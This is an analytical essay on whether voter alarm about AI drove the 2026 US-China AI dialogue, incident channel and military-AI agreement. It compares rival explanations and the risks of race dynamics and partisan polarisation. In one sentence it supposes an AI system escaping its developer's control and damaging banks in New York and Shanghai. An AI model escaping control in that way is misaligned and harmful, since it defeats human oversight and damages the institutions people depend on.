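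In late October, 3 percent of voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll called AI the most important problem facing the country. Without a figure from the same poll before September, we can't tell whether Coxon's warning had a lasting effect. Democrats won the midterms on November 3. During the campaign, an ad in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction, but most discussion of AI was about data centers, jobs and corruption.

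Two weeks after the election, the incident channel was still mostly a plan. Public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on minimum "guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what these would be, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation. Bessent said on November 20 that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government published details of the guardrails.

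### Whether public opinion caused the agreements

The alarm that followed Coxon's resignation can't have caused the decision to hold AI talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that the US and China had agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying in September that officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing". Public pressure may at most have helped turn those talks into a formal dialogue.

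Public alarm's influence on the incident channel is harder to judge. Bessent announced the American proposal 12 days after Coxon resigned, so alarm could have contributed, but voters had mostly complained about data centers, jobs and the pace of AI, and no published poll seems to have found demand for a hotline to Beijing. A president who wanted to calm voters would probably have offered something they were more likely to notice.

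In November 2024, when few voters cared about AI, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement that Bessent described extends this principle to other major military operations, so public pressure isn't needed to explain it.

The midterms don't explain Trump's language in Shenzhen very well either. He had already mentioned guardrails on September 13, seven weeks before the election. In Shenzhen he went slightly further by agreeing with Xi that they were needed, but he still hadn't committed the United States to any particular limit.

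The table compares public opinion with the main rival explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | The channel followed a surge of attention, shortly before an election | The talks were planned in May, and voters hadn't asked for a channel | Records of advisers adding the channel after September 8 and citing voters |
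| China's requests | Xi had called for international cooperation on AI | The United States said it had proposed the channel | Earlier Chinese drafts containing the same proposal |
| Companies' appeals | Executives warned of danger, and some attended the summit dinner | They mainly asked for a slowdown, which Trump refused | Company proposals that match the final text |
| Security incidents | Bessent described the channel as a response to national security risks | Neither government said which incidents would trigger an alert | Secret reports of an incident just before the proposal |
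| Trump's wish for a deal | The leaders announced the AI agreements together with trade agreements | This doesn't explain why they chose AI | Officials adding or dropping AI items to balance the trade talks |

OpenAI asked governments to set up secure channels for sharing security concerns and threats, which closely resembles what Trump and Xi announced. But ABC News dates the request to the week of the summit, so it probably came after Bessent had announced the American proposal. OpenAI may have made the same request privately before then.

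The vagueness of the AI agreements is most consistent with Trump wanting a deal. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs. The leaders extended a trade truce by two months and kept working toward lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, and the White House said China would buy American coal. A dialogue and a hotline gave both leaders something more to announce while requiring them to give up almost nothing.

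The midterms may have influenced Trump's diplomacy in another way. In Shenzhen he asked Xi to buy more from American farmers. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen said a farm deal could help Trump at home after Republican losses in agricultural states. If that was why he asked, voters did affect his dealings with China, but over farm exports rather than AI rules.

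Public opinion probably played a small part at most. Officials had already planned AI talks and had security reasons to want warnings, and both leaders wanted a successful summit. Voters' concern may have made AI a more attractive subject for an announcement.

Internal records could take decades to appear, but the next year will provide some evidence. If the dialogue depends on public pressure, it will probably slow down when AI gets less news coverage. If officials value it for security reasons, they will probably keep meeting and agree on which incidents to report even then.

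### How attention could backfire

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nobody was hurt, but many Americans feared that their country had fallen behind. Within a year, Congress created NASA and passed a law to fund science education. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist. Sputnik made competition with the Soviets a much more prominent issue, and politicians responded by competing harder.

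An AI disaster could have the same effect if Americans blamed China for it. Suppose a Chinese AI system shut down hospitals across the United States. Some voters would want inspectors in Chinese data centers, while others would want stronger American systems as quickly as possible. A president can order stronger American systems without Beijing's consent, so that would probably happen first.

Bessent already made this argument after the Shenzhen summit, when he said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between that race and the agreement on military decisions. But if every Chinese cyberattack becomes a reason to move faster, more public fear of AI could make a slowdown less likely.

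An accident at an American company would be less likely than a disaster blamed on China to intensify the AI race between the two countries, though it might lead only to domestic rules. A disaster would be most likely to lead to a treaty if it harmed both countries and neither could easily blame the other, for example if an AI system escaped its developer's control and damaged banks in New York and Shanghai.

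Party conflict is another danger. In the Maryland survey, about three quarters of both Republicans and Democrats favored a treaty on autonomous weapons. Suppose the parties fought an election over such a treaty, and support rose to 90 percent among Democrats but fell to 40 percent among Republicans. If the two groups were the same size, overall support would fall only from 76 to 65 percent. A poll would still show majority support, even though most Republicans no longer favored the treaty.

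Since the 1960s, neither party has held the 67 Senate seats needed to approve a treaty on its own. To approve an AI treaty, many Republican senators would have to vote against most of their own supporters. This conflict might help voters choose between candidates but also make ratification impossible.

Something similar happened with climate change. In 2001, Democrats were only about 10 points more likely than Republicans to tell Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2010, the gap was about 40 points. Democrats gained an issue that many of their voters cared about, but the Senate became even less likely to approve a climate treaty that needed Republican votes.

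Supporters of international AI rules therefore need candidates to disagree enough to give voters a choice, but they also need enough support in both parties to approve a treaty. Making AI a bigger election issue isn't enough to achieve both. Primaries may offer a way to do so, because voters can replace an opponent of the treaty with a supporter from the same party.

### Signs that voters are constraining leaders

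Speeches are poor evidence that voters constrain politicians, because a politician can promise AI rules without giving up anything. A candidate's change of position under pressure is better evidence, particularly if it annoys the candidate's donors or contradicts the party's leader.

Candidates have already changed position on data centers, as Governor Greg Abbott did in Texas. Hashim and colleagues report that a super PAC Trump supports attacked Democrats for their links to data centers. Trump himself kept promoting the centers, but Republicans evidently feared voters on this issue. No comparable shift on international rules was visible in 2026.

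It would be stronger evidence if a president gave up something the administration had said it valued, for example by accepting Chinese inspectors, limiting the training of American models or spending heavily on verification. An incident channel is useful, but it leaves both countries free to build whatever they want. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened restrictions on the AI chips that China could use, so it wasn't offering China much elsewhere either.

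Even a concession that requires sacrifice could have a cause other than voter pressure, such as a secret warning from intelligence agencies. Researchers can check by looking at who changes position first. Voter pressure should move senators facing close elections before those in safe seats, and it should be strongest where many people care about AI. If secret information is the cause, members of the intelligence committees should move first, whatever their voters think.

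Votes against a politician's own party are useful for the same reason. If 15 Republican senators facing reelection backed a resolution for AI talks that a Republican president opposed, they would risk a primary challenge and would presumably expect to gain general election votes in return. Support for a resolution that both parties' leaders backed would be much weaker evidence that senators expected to gain votes.

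Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The September agreement would be more useful if they named the officials who will staff the incident channel and specified which incidents those officials must report. Doing so would do little political harm to either leader. An agreement to let each country inspect some of the other's data centers would be much more surprising, and would give researchers a real concession to explain.
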